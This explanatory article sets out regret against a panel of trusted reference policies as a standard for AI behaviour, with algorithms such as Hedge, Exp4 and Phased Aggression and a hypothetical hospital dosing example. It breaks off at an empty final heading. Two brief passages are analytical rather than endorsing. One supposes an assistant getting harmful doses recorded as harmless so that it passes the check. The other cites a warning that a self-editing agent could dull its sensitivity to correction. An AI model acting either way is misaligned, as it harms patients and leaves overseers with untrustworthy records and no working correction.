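# Defining acceptable AI behaviour as bounded regret against a panel of reference policies

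## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its regret against reference policies?

Bounded regret against a panel of reference policies defines acceptable behaviour for an AI system by comparison. The people responsible for the system pick reference policies, which are ways of making the same decisions that these people already trust, such as a human expert, a written rule or an older program. They require the system to do almost as well as the best of them, and the system's regret is the amount by which it falls short of that best policy. The idea comes from the statistics and game theory of the 1950s. Researchers have since worked out how small an algorithm can keep its regret in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes predictions and learns from each result.

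In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour motivate regret with the example of a designer who sells a client a sophisticated algorithm. The algorithm runs for some time and makes some costly decisions. The designer doesn't want the client to come back and point out that his own simple policy would have cost much less. Regret is the difference between what the algorithm cost and what the simple policy would have cost.

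### The definition

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that fixes what to do in each situation. Every decision gets a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that scores how bad it was, and the horizon T is the number of decisions over which the losses add up. A reference policy is a policy against which people judge the system, and the panel is the set of reference policies they use. (Learning theory calls the panel the comparator class.) Write ℓₜ(S) for the loss of the system S at decision t, and ℓₜ(π) for the loss that a reference policy π would have had there. The system is acceptable if

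$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(S) \;-\; \min_{\pi \in \text{panel}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi) \;\le\; B$$

where B is a tolerance that somebody has to state in advance. The left-hand side is the regret against the panel.

In an imaginary hospital, an AI assistant proposes 10,000 drug doses. Each dose has a loss between 0, meaning it did the patient no avoidable harm, and 1, the worst harm on the scale. The panel has three reference policies.

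| Policy | Total loss over 10,000 doses | Assistant's regret against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 240 | 20 |
| Written protocol | 200 | 60 |
| Older software | 310 | −50 |
| AI assistant | 260 | – |

Regret can be negative, and the assistant's regret against the older software is negative because the assistant does better. Its regret against the panel as a whole is 60, or 0.006 per dose, because panel regret is measured against the best member, which is the protocol, with the lowest total. A hospital with a tolerance of 100 would accept the assistant, and one with a tolerance of 50 would not.

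"Best on the panel" means the best single policy for the whole run. The protocol may prescribe differently for a child and an adult, but the comparison may not switch from the protocol to the clinician for the patients on whom the clinician happened to do better. This restriction matters because, as Blum and Mansour show, no algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best choice at every separate step. In their proof, an adversary looks at the algorithm's probabilities, gives a loss of 0 to the option it is least likely to take, and gives a loss of 1 to all the others. With N options and T decisions, the regret is then at least T(1 − 1/N), or about 6,667 for three options and 10,000 decisions.

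### How regret grows

A regret of 60 after 10,000 doses does not determine the regret after a million. If regret grows in proportion to the number of doses, T, it reaches 6,000 and the assistant is still 0.006 worse per dose. If it grows like the square root of T, it reaches 600 and the shortfall per dose drops to 0.0006. If it has stopped growing, it stays at 60.

Regret is linear when it grows in proportion to T, and sensible-looking habits can produce it. For example, a commuter with two roads to work takes whichever has had fewer jams so far, and the first road when they are level. The first road is jammed on odd days and the second on even days. On day one the roads are level, so he takes the first and meets a jam. On day two the second road has the better record, so he takes it and meets another. The roads are then level again, so the pattern repeats and he meets a jam every day. A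 neighbour who never changes roads meets one every other day, so after T days the commuter's regret is at least T/2. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same construction to prove that copying the best option so far can fail.

Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per decision tends to zero. For example, a café owner guesses each morning what fraction of the day's pastries will sell, and her loss is the square of the error. She always guesses the average fraction from all past days. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves that this method's regret against the best fixed guess is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if an adversary chooses the fractions. That is about 41 after 10,000 days and about 59 after a million. The bound grows slowly because one more day moves an average over t days by at most roughly 1/t, and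 the sum of these movements grows logarithmically. The commuter also relies on the past, but he jumps from one road to the other, while the café owner's guess shifts gradually. Algorithms that achieve low regret against a panel avoid such jumps by randomizing their choices.

Researchers often call an algorithm with sublinear regret "no-regret". The phrase misleads newcomers, since the total shortfall may go on growing forever.

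Regret is constant if it stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. This is possible, for example, when one option is perfect. Suppose a driver has three routes, one of which never jams, and hears every evening which routes jammed that day. Each morning she picks at random among the routes that have not yet jammed. Blum and Mansour's bound implies that, however many years she drives, the expected number of jams she meets is at most the natural logarithm of the number of routes, which is about 1.1 here. But a panel seldom has a perfect member, and none of the three in the hospital example is perfect.

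### What the system gets to see

Whether a system can keep its regret to a given growth rate depends partly on what it learns after each decision. Under full feedback, it learns the loss that every option would have produced. For example, someone who plans picnics by one of several weather forecasts can use the next day's weather to check all of them, including the ones he ignored. Under bandit feedback, the system learns only the loss from the option it took. Blum and Mansour give the example of a driver commuting to work, who learns how long her own route took but not how long the others would have taken.

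Feedback can also be less complete than in either case. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions the spam filter, which receives feedback from users only on the emails it lets through to the inbox.

Dosing is a bandit problem because the hospital observes how a patient fared on the dose she received, but not how she would have fared on the clinician's dose if it was different. The totals of 240, 200 and 310 are made-up figures that keep the arithmetic clear. A real hospital would have to estimate them, and any error in the estimates would carry over into the regret.

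### From Savage and Hannan to AI safety

The comparison was first used to make a single decision. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a theory of statistical decisions modelled on two-player games. In a 1951 review of it, Leonard Savage proposed scoring an act by how far it falls short of the best act available in the same state of the world. The minimax rule then selects the act whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. John Milnor seems to have suggested the name "regret" that year, according to Orabona's historical notes. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called the quantity "loss". He disliked the word "regret" because he found it "charged with emotion" and thought it wrongly suggested that the person always finds out how large the shortfall was.

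Savage argued for scoring an act by its shortfall from the best act, and not by its outcome alone, using the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test of the ladder is wrong one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, trusting the test costs 1.45 on average, against 1 for throwing the ladder away. A person who minimises the worst expected cost must therefore ignore the test and throw away even a ladder that passes. Throwing the ladder away can fall short of the best act by 2, while trusting the test falls short by at most 0.45 on average, so a person who minimises the worst shortfall, or regret, uses the test. Savage found it absurd to ignore the test, and it is hard to disagree. He was less sure of the minimax rule as a whole,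 and in a preface dated 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statistics.

James Hannan extended the idea from a single decision to repeated ones. His 1957 paper gave a randomised strategy for a repeated two-player game whose average regret, measured against the best fixed move in hindsight, tends to zero. In each round, the player responds to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, report that few people besides his students knew the details, perhaps because of his cryptic style and notation. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the result in the 1990s. Hannan's strategies also solve the problem of choosing among forecasters, which is similar to choosing among the members of a panel.

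Some work on AI safety now measures regret against trusted policies. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a human operator or a trusted AI policy, and prove that it has sublinear regret against the best of its mentors. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) traces many intuitions about alignment to the expectation that a system which makes mistakes will improve by adjusting to correction. It also warns that regret theorems assume a specified update rule and set of hypotheses, while an agent that can edit itself may make itself less sensitive to outside feedback. A regret bound proved for the original agent need not hold for the edited one.

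### Three other definitions

The most familiar alternative is to write down what is good and have the system maximise it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, do this for an AI that makes decisions for a society. They call an agent aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future welfare, with later welfare counting for less. They then relax this to "probably approximately aligned" policies, which with high probability come within a small margin of the best achievable welfare. In terms of regret, the panel contains every possible policy. This approach requires a measure of welfare for the whole society and a very accurate model of how the world responds to each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could serve as a primary tool for social decisions.

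Another problem with maximisation, which Ebtekar and Cohen stress, is that designers cannot specify the objective precisely, so a capable maximiser may score well by harmful means that nobody intended. A panel lowers the standard from the best conceivable score to the best score among a few known policies, which a system can meet without doing anything unusual. But the definition still allows unusual behaviour, so an assistant that learned to get harmful doses recorded as harmless could have a total loss of 0, hence a regret of −200, and pass. Ebtekar and Cohen present their regret bound as a result about capability and prove a separate theorem about safety.

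A second alternative is an absolute limit on harm. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's "safe" policies are an example. Every action such a policy might take must, with high probability, lead to states from which the best available policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least some threshold ω. How well other policies would have done is irrelevant. In the hospital, a limit of 250 on total loss would rule out the assistant at 260 and admit the clinician at 240, and adding a much better policy to the panel would change neither result. Limits can fail, however, by leaving the system with no permitted actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's method for making an existing policy safe removes every action it cannot verify, and with a poor enough model of the world it removes them all. A regret requirement adjusts to hard conditions because the policies on the panel face them too.

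The third option is to keep the system close to one trusted policy. Ebtekar and Cohen describe earlier work by Cohen and colleagues in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, and so avoids any action the human would never take. Closeness compares actions while regret compares results, so a system can do well on either measure and badly on the other. An assistant that copied the clinician on 9,950 doses and made the worst possible error on the other 50 would look like a faithful imitation, yet its total loss could be as high as 290. Another assistant might never propose the clinician's dose and still have a total loss of 240. Closeness works better when the score is unreliable, because it restricts the system's actions even where the score shows no problem. But it also leads the system to copy the clinician's mistakes, and in the example the protocol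 results in fewer mistakes.

### Differences and levels

The regret definition is attractive because its users need only a way to score outcomes and a few policies whose results they would accept. They don't need a full account of good dosing, or agreement on why the protocol is right when it differs from the clinician.

A limit on regret does not limit the losses themselves, because regret is only the difference between two totals. If every total in the hospital rose by 1,000, the protocol would lose 1,200 and the assistant 1,260. Patients would be far worse off, but the regret would still be 60. A panel of bad policies therefore makes a bad system acceptable. A total also doesn't show whether the loss came from thousands of trivial errors or from a few that no later success could repair.

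The system's total loss can exceed that of any reference policy by at most the tolerance. Putting a ceiling on that loss therefore requires separate evidence about how much the reference policies would lose, though evidence about one of them is enough. If the hospital has good grounds to believe that the protocol would lose no more than 200 on these patients, a tolerance of 60 limits the assistant's loss to 260. The hospital can't set this limit if its records on the protocol come from healthier patients.

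## How can a system match the best policy on a panel without knowing which one it is?

A system can match the best policy on a panel by picking a policy at random to follow for each decision, then shifting the odds towards those with the smallest total loss so far. The standard algorithm for this is Hedge, also called "exponential weights", which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1997 after similar methods by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth. Researchers call the reference policies "experts", although the mathematics doesn't require them to be good.

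### The algorithm

Hedge needs full feedback. Its steps, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out in much the same form, are these:

1. Give each of the N policies a weight of 1.
2. Before each decision, pick one policy at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and do what it prescribes.
3. Observe the loss of every policy, including those the system did not pick.
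4. Multiply each policy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss it has just had, and go back to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate, which the designer fixes in advance. A high rate makes the weights fall quickly.

Four doses from the imaginary hospital show how the weights change. The learning rate is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a loss of 1 halves a policy's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged. Each cell lists the values for the clinician, the protocol and the software, in that order.

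| Dose | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | System's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1, ½ | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | ½, 1, ½ | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | ¼, 1, ¼ | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

The protocol has lost 1 in total and the other two have lost 2 each. The system's expected total is 1.9, so its regret is 0.9. The protocol failed on the fourth dose, when the system relied on it most, but its weight only fell to ½, still twice that of either of the others.

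A rate of 0.69 is much too high for a long run. For three policies and 10,000 doses, the rate with the best guarantee is about 0.03, at which a loss of 1 reduces a policy's weight by only 3%. If the policies finished with the total losses given earlier (200 for the protocol, 240 for the clinician and 310 for the software), Hedge would end up picking the protocol 74% of the time, the clinician 23% and the software 3%.

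### Why the regret stays small

Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), whatever the losses are. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves a bound twice as large and leaves the tighter bound as an exercise. Both proofs work by tracking the total weight of all the policies. L(S) denotes the system's expected total loss, and L* denotes the total loss of the best policy.

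The total weight starts at N. By the end it can't be lower than the weight of the best policy alone, which is e^(−ηL*).

Each decision multiplies the total weight by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the panel, where each policy counts in proportion to the probability of picking it. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about random numbers between 0 and 1, that average is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the system's expected loss on that decision. After T decisions the total weight is therefore at most N times e^(−ηL(S) + η²T/8). So if the system loses a lot, the total weight must become small, which can happen only if the best policy has lost a lot too.

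Putting the two limits together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$L(S) - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the regret from not knowing at the start which policy is best. It is large when the learning rate is low, because bad policies then keep their weight for a long time. The second term is the regret from overreacting to recent losses. The learning rate η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and they then sum to √(T ln N / 2).

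In the hospital each term is about 37, so the regret is at most about 74 and the expected total loss at most about 274. If the hospital could see what every policy would have lost, this bound would justify accepting Hedge before treating any patients under a tolerance of 100, but not a tolerance of 50.

The guarantee covers the average over the algorithm's random picks, so a single run can do worse. By a standard concentration inequality, the actual total exceeds the expected total by more than 122 in at most one run in twenty. The designer also needs to know T, how long the system will run, to set the rate. If T is unknown, the rate can fall over time as 2√(ln N / t), and Seldin gives the resulting bound as √(T ln N), or about 105 for the hospital.

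When the best policy rarely errs, the regret bound of 74 is far too pessimistic. An intermediate step in Seldin's proof implies that the regret is at most (ln N)/η plus η/2 times the system's own expected loss. If the hospital knows beforehand that its best policy will lose about 200, it can set the rate η to 0.1, and the regret is then at most about 22. If the hospital is wrong about the 200, the same rate guarantees only that the regret is at most 136. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called AdaHedge that adjusts the rate as it goes and has a regret of roughly √(L* ln N), where L* is the best policy's loss. The case where the best policy rarely errs matters for safety because people are unlikely to choose policies that fail often for a panel.

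### Why the system picks at random

Suppose a system uses a fixed rule, with no randomness, to select a policy from the record so far. An adversary who knows the rule can predict the next policy and give it a loss of 1 and all the others a loss of 0. After T decisions the system has lost T. The N policies have also lost T between them, so the best of them has lost at most T/N, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/N). The commuter who met a jam every day is an example with two policies. Hedge avoids this by choosing its policy at random, since the adversary may know the probabilities but must set the losses before the draw.

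The café owner in the earlier example didn't need randomness because she could guess a number between two others and her loss, squared error, was convex. With a convex loss, the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. A system can likewise take the weighted average of three recommended doses if the loss is convex in the dose, but it can't average two different drugs.

### Why no algorithm does much better

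If a separate fair coin toss sets each policy's loss to 0 or 1 on each decision, past tosses carry no information about the next one, so every algorithm expects to lose T/2. But the best policy in hindsight will usually have lost less than that, because one of several runs of tosses is likely to be lucky. Seldin reports that for large N and T this gap approaches √(T ln N / 2), which is Hedge's bound. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of T or the square root of ln N.

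With three policies and 10,000 decisions, luck alone produces a regret of about 42. This happens even though the system has done nothing wrong and no reference policy is better than any other, because the benchmark takes the best of three runs of tosses while the system gets only one. A tolerance must allow for this luck, or it will reject systems that could not have done better.

An adversary can cause more regret than random coin flips. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) gives the worst case for a panel of five when the system and the adversary both know the number of decisions in advance. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) gives the constants for panels of two, three and four. For 10,000 decisions, the worst-case regrets are roughly as follows.

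| Policies on the panel | Lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 69 | 90 |

A tolerance of 50 is therefore slightly tighter than any algorithm can guarantee for every possible sequence of losses. A hospital that wants that guarantee must assume something about the losses, for example that the best policy's total loss is small.

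Hedge isn't quite the best algorithm for a small panel. Calder and Drenska (2026) report in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* that Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that no algorithm in Hedge's family reaches the lowest possible constant. The gap closes as the panel grows. The worst case is also rather contrived. With three or four policies, the adversary ranks them by their record so far and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones do well. Patients seem unlikely to behave like this, so the regret in practice should usually be lower.

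### What a larger panel costs

The bound depends on the number of policies, N, only through its logarithm. Over 10,000 decisions, Hedge's bound is 74 for 3 policies, 130 for 30, 169 for 300 and 263 for a million. This is because N appears in the proof only as the total weight at the start. Weights shrink exponentially, so a bad policy loses its influence once its total loss exceeds a better policy's by a fairly small amount. Doubling the number of bad policies is offset once each one's weight has halved one more time.

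Adding a policy can lower the total loss of the best member but never raise it. In the hospital, going from 3 policies to 300 raises the regret bound by 95, so it lowers the guaranteed total loss if one of the new policies would lose less than 105. This is a mathematical reason to prefer large panels, but the hospital would have to work out what all 300 policies would have done for every patient. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains that Hedge can also start with unequal weights, which makes the guarantee stronger for policies that start with more weight.

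Many members of a large panel may be almost equally good. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) presents an algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, whose regret against, say, the top tenth of a panel hardly depends on the number of policies. However, the constants are large. For 10,000 decisions, its worst-case bound against the top tenth is about 430, which is higher than Hedge's bound against the single best of a trillion policies.

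A panel can have a trillion policies or more when one decision has many parts. Suppose a hospital must choose 30 of its 1,000 patients for an extra review each day. There are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to do this, and Hedge can treat each as a policy. Fan and colleagues proved that Hedge is always close to the best method for problems of this kind, in which a decision is a list of d yes-or-no choices. Its regret is within a factor of about √(log d) of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

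Whether that factor disappears depends on the problem. When the system must choose a fixed number m of items from d, with m between log d and √d, Hedge is worse than the best algorithm by a factor of √(log d). The patient reviews fall in this range, where the factor is about 3, ignoring constants. Fan and colleagues show that no learning rate helps. If the rate is low, Hedge learns too slowly when losses stay the same every day. If the rate is high, the adversary can make one item look good and then alternate its losses, so that Hedge keeps reacting too late. They also give a different algorithm that reaches the lowest regret rate for this problem.

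Hedge is optimal, up to a constant, when the decision consists of separate tasks, each with its own panel. Following one policy from one panel is the single-task case, so the 2025 results give no reason to replace Hedge there.

### When the system sees only the result of its own choice

Hedge can't run under bandit feedback, because step 3 needs the losses of the policies that the system didn't pick. The Exp3 algorithm, by Auer and colleagues, uses estimated losses instead. After picking a policy, the system divides the loss it observes by the probability it had of picking that policy. It records the result as that policy's loss and records 0 for all the others. For example, if it picks the protocol with probability ¼ and sees a loss of 0.5, it records a loss of 2. The protocol gets this loss a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. Exp3 then updates the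 weights exactly as Hedge does.

Estimates that jump between 0 and large numbers are noisy, which increases regret. Seldin's proof for Hedge contains the average squared loss, which is at most 1. With the estimates it can be as large as N, so the bound becomes √(2TN ln N), or about 257 for the hospital. This bound grows much faster with the size of the panel. With 300 policies it is 5,850, which is close to useless for 10,000 doses. No algorithm can avoid this dependence on panel size when the policies have nothing in common. If one policy is better than the rest by only about √(N/T) per decision, the system can't try each policy often enough to identify the best one, and its regret is at least of order √(NT).

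Reference policies usually do have something in common, since they choose among the same actions. Exp4, also by Auer and colleagues, makes use of this by asking every policy for its advice before acting. In the hospital it would work as follows:

1. Every policy states how likely it would be to prescribe each of the available doses.
2. The system averages these probabilities, counting each policy by its weight, and draws a dose from the result.
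3. It observes the loss and divides it by the probability with which it drew that dose.
4. It charges each policy this estimate times the probability that the policy gave to the dose, and updates the weights as Hedge does.

If the clinician and the protocol would both have given the dose, Exp4 uses that patient's outcome to evaluate both. Its regret bound is √(2TK ln N), where T is the number of patients, K the number of actions and N the number of policies. For 10,000 patients, four possible doses and 300 policies, the bound is about 676, compared with 5,850 for Exp3. With three policies, Exp4's bound is 296 and Exp3's is 257, so the hospital would do better to use Exp3.

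Exp4's regret is close to the best possible. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves that regret must grow at least like √(TK ln(N/K)) when feedback is somewhat more restricted than usual. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) proves the same lower bound for the ordinary setting, and Kale's 2014 algorithm attains it. The 2024 paper also proves an upper bound that depends on how much the policies agree, which is encouraging for panels of trusted policies because they may well agree on most cases.

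Bandit feedback also means that some patients must receive doses the better policies would have avoided, because the hospital learns only from the doses it gives. Under full feedback, it could learn how bad the software is without ever using it.

### When losses are random

The bounds so far hold even when an adversary chooses the losses, but many real losses look more like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Seldin gives the example of medical treatments, where outcomes are uncertain but the patients are not playing against the algorithm.

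With random losses and full feedback, the commuter's rule of following the leader works. If one policy is better than another by an average of Δ per decision, the chance that the worse one has the better record after t decisions is at most e^(−tΔ²/2). These chances add up to a finite number however long the system runs, so the regret stays below a constant. Regret here is measured against the policy with the lowest expected loss, not the one that happened to do best. By that measure, every algorithm has zero regret in the coin-tossing example. Under bandit feedback, the regret grows like ln T because the system has to keep checking the policies that look worse.

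A constant regret bound may still be large, and when good policies are nearly equal it is useful only over a very long run. The constant here is roughly the sum of 2/Δ over the weaker policies. In the hospital, the clinician is worse than the protocol by 0.004 per dose and the software is worse than it by 0.011, so the constant is about 680. Hedge's bound takes about 850,000 doses to reach 680, and following the clinician for all 10,000 doses would give a regret of only 40.

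The designer rarely knows whether losses are random. Luo and Schapire's AdaNormalHedge works without this information. Its regret is almost constant when losses are random and the best policy's expected loss is lower than every other policy's by a fixed margin. Otherwise, its regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

### What the theorem assumes

Hedge's bound requires losses between 0 and 1. If some dose could do 100 times the harm that counts as 1, the bound would rise from 74 to about 7,400. The hospital can return the bound to 74 by rescaling losses so that the worst possible harm counts as 1, but each unit is then as bad as that worst harm. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) proves a lower bound for losses without a fixed ceiling, using a case in which one policy never incurs a loss and each of the others incurs one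 only rarely. Until the first loss arrives, every policy has a record of zero losses, so no algorithm can tell them apart.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded losses are the true ones. Random errors do limited damage if they cancel out on average, and Exp3 works entirely from estimates of this kind. Consistent errors can do more damage. If the hospital's records missed 0.02 of the software's harm per dose, the software's recorded total would be 110 instead of 310. That is lower than the protocol's total, so Hedge would shift towards the software. Hedge would still have low regret on the recorded losses, but patients would get doses from the worst policy on the panel.

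Finally, the losses must be the same whatever the system does. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) states this condition when it uses Hedge, by having the adversary generate all the rewards "upfront", and Seldin fixes the whole table of losses before the first decision. The algebra of the proof would still work without this condition, because it uses only the losses that policies get during the run. But those would no longer be the losses that the policies would have had on their own. Suppose the assistant gives a patient too high a dose on Monday, and on Tuesday even the protocol's dose can't prevent harm. The protocol then gets a loss on Tuesday that it would have avoided if the hospital had followed it on Monday, and the assistant's regret looks smaller because of its own mistake. The same happens when other people change their behaviour in response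 to the system.

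## Can one trusted policy be given a stronger guarantee than the others?

If a system can see what every policy on the panel would have lost, it can keep its expected loss within about 1 of one chosen policy's and still learn from the others. If it sees only the results of its own choices, such a strong guarantee for one policy usually stops it from learning about the rest.

The hospital might want a stronger guarantee for its clinician because it has relied on her for years. Hedge's regret bound of 74 is the same against every policy, so if Hedge replaced the clinician, the total loss could be up to 74 higher than if she had stayed in charge. The hospital may prefer a far smaller bound against the clinician, even if the bounds against the protocol and the software are larger. The clinician is then the baseline, the one reference policy with a stronger guarantee than the rest.

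### Why a head start is not enough

Hedge can do worse than the baseline even when no policy on the panel does better than the baseline. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) describes two policies, one that fails on odd decisions and one that fails on even ones. Over 10,000 decisions, each loses 5,000. Hedge, at the learning rate with the best guarantee, loses about 5,029, because after each failure it shifts a little weight to the policy that will fail next.

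An obvious remedy is to give the baseline more starting weight. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, studied unequal starting weights to handle infinite panels, such as polynomials of every degree, where equal weights are impossible. Their algorithm adds a fixed penalty to each policy's total loss, larger for policies with less starting weight. It then subtracts a random amount from each total and follows the policy with the lowest result. The regret against a policy with starting weight w is of order √(T ln(1/w)).

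Constant regret against one policy is possible, but it takes more than giving that policy a large weight. The formula above seems to allow it when the weight is close enough to 1, and Lattimore (2015) draws that conclusion in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. But Hutter and Poland's explicit bound has an extra term of order √T, even for the policy with the largest weight.

Hedge has the same difficulty. If the clinician starts with 90% of the weight and the other two with 5% each, the bound against the clinician falls from 74 to 41, and the bound against the others rises to 138. Most of the 41 comes from Hedge overreacting to recent losses, which a lower learning rate reduces but a larger starting weight doesn't. With a rate of 0.0008 and 99.92% of the starting weight on the clinician, the bound against her is about 2, but the bound against the others is about 9,800, which is nearly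 useless when the worst possible loss is 10,000.

Even-Dar and colleagues proved that no tuning can fix this for a rule whose probabilities depend only on the gap between two policies' totals, as Hedge's do. Suppose a rival beats the baseline on every decision, and the rule takes ρ decisions to raise the rival's probability from at most a half to two thirds. The regret against the rival is then at least ρ/3. The probability rises by at least a sixth over those ρ decisions, so at least one of them raises it by 1/(6ρ) or more. An adversary can bring the totals to that point and then make the two policies fail alternately. The rule then moves back and forth across the same step, losing at least 1/(6ρ) on every pair of decisions. Over a long run, this adds up to a regret of about T/(12ρ) against both the baseline and the rival. A slow rule therefore risks a large regret against the rival, while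 a fast one risks a large regret against the baseline. The product of the two regrets grows at least in proportion to T, so a rule with constant regret against the baseline has linear regret against the rival.

An algorithm can avoid this result by scoring the other policies relative to the baseline. D-Prod, which Even-Dar and colleagues also describe, gives the baseline a starting weight of 1 − η and divides the remaining η among the other policies. After each decision it multiplies a policy's weight by 1 + ηd, where d is the baseline's loss minus the policy's loss. The baseline's weight never changes, since its d is always 0. The regret against a policy with starting weight w is at most ln(1/w)/η plus η times the sum of d² over the run. For the baseline the sum is 0, so the bound is ln(1/(1 − η))/η, which is about 1. In the hospital example, the clinician is the baseline, and the bound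 against each of the other policies is about 645.

### Phased Aggression

Phased Aggression, the main algorithm in the same paper, gets a similar guarantee out of any learner with a known regret bound R. It needs full feedback, and it works like this:

1. Let the learner make each decision with probability 1/R, and follow the baseline otherwise.
2. Keep a record of what every policy would have lost since the current phase began.
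3. When the best policy's total in that record is at least 2R lower than the baseline's, start a new phase. Double the learner's share, clear the record and restart the learner from scratch.
4. Once the share can't double any further, leave every decision to the learner.

If the learner is Hedge, R is 74 in the hospital. The table shows how the phases would go.

| Phase | Learner's share | Lead over the clinician at the start, at least | Most it can lose to the clinician during the phase |
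|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 11% | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 86% | 63 | 64 |
| 8 | 100% | 127 | 74 |

The last column follows from the learner's guarantee that it loses at most 74 to any policy. Only the learner's share of the decisions can lose anything to the clinician, so a share of 4/74 loses at most 4. The leads follow from the rule that a phase ends only once the best policy is at least 148 ahead of the clinician. The learner is within 74 of the best policy, so it is then at least 74 ahead of the clinician, and a share of 4/74 gives a lead of at least 4. Each phase can therefore lose at most 1 more than earlier phases have gained, so the expected regret against the clinician never exceeds 1, whenever the run stops.

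The regret against the best policy is at most about 2R in each phase. The number of phases grows like the logarithm of R, so the total regret is of order R log R, or about 1,100 in the hospital. The hospital doesn't need this bound, because a system that loses at most 241 has a regret of at most 41 against the protocol, which loses 200.

With these figures, however, the hospital would learn almost nothing. The protocol beats the clinician by only 40 over the whole run, so its lead never reaches 148, the first phase never ends, and the clinician makes nearly 99% of the decisions throughout. At the same difference per dose, the hospital would have to plan for about 137,000 doses before the protocol's lead could end even the first phase. Phased Aggression suits a hospital that strongly prefers its clinician and would change its practice only for a large improvement.

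A stronger guarantee against the baseline requires some extra regret against the best policy. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order √T against the best policy must, for some sequence of losses, also have regret of order √T against the baseline. Even allowing regret of √(T log T)/10 against the best policy is not enough to keep regret against the baseline constant, but little more is needed. *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (Andoni and Panigrahy, 2013) reports that, with two policies, regret of order √(T log T) against one is compatible with regret against the other that shrinks towards zero. For 10,000 decisions, √(T log T) is about 3 times √T, ignoring constants.

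The hospital can't give this stronger guarantee for both the clinician and the protocol. It would have to do almost as well as whichever turns out better, and the lowest possible regret in that comparison is of order √T.

### When the horizon is unknown

Phased Aggression needs R in advance, and R usually depends on the horizon. It is also designed for worst-case losses, so it learns no faster when the losses are random and one policy is clearly better. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) remove both limitations with COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that also needs full feedback. It first runs Phased Aggression with a guess of 2 for R. Whenever the learner's observed regret exceeds the guess, the algorithm at least doubles the guess and restarts with a small share for the learner.

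For a panel of N policies, the algorithm guarantees regret of order log² T against the baseline in any environment. Its guarantee against the best policy depends on how the losses are generated. If an adversary sets them and reacts only mildly to what the system has done, the regret is of order √(T log N) log² T. If they are independent random draws and one policy is better than every other by at least Δ per decision, the regret is of order (log N) log² T / Δ.

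The regret against the baseline is thus constant up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large in a short run. At 10,000 decisions, log² T is about 85 before any constant factor, which is more than Hedge's whole bound of 74. At a million, it is about 191, compared with 741 for Hedge. So the theorem is useful for systems that make millions of decisions, but adds little for the hospital.

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. They compared it with NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, and with SPY, a fund that tracks the index. Two versions of Hedge built up large regret against both, while COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one period of about 2,500 trading days. In a second experiment, an opponent in a repeated game switched strategies to mislead algorithms like Hedge. The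 average regret of COMPASS-Hedge fell towards zero whether the baseline was good or bad, even where following the baseline alone would have produced linear regret.

### What changes under bandit feedback

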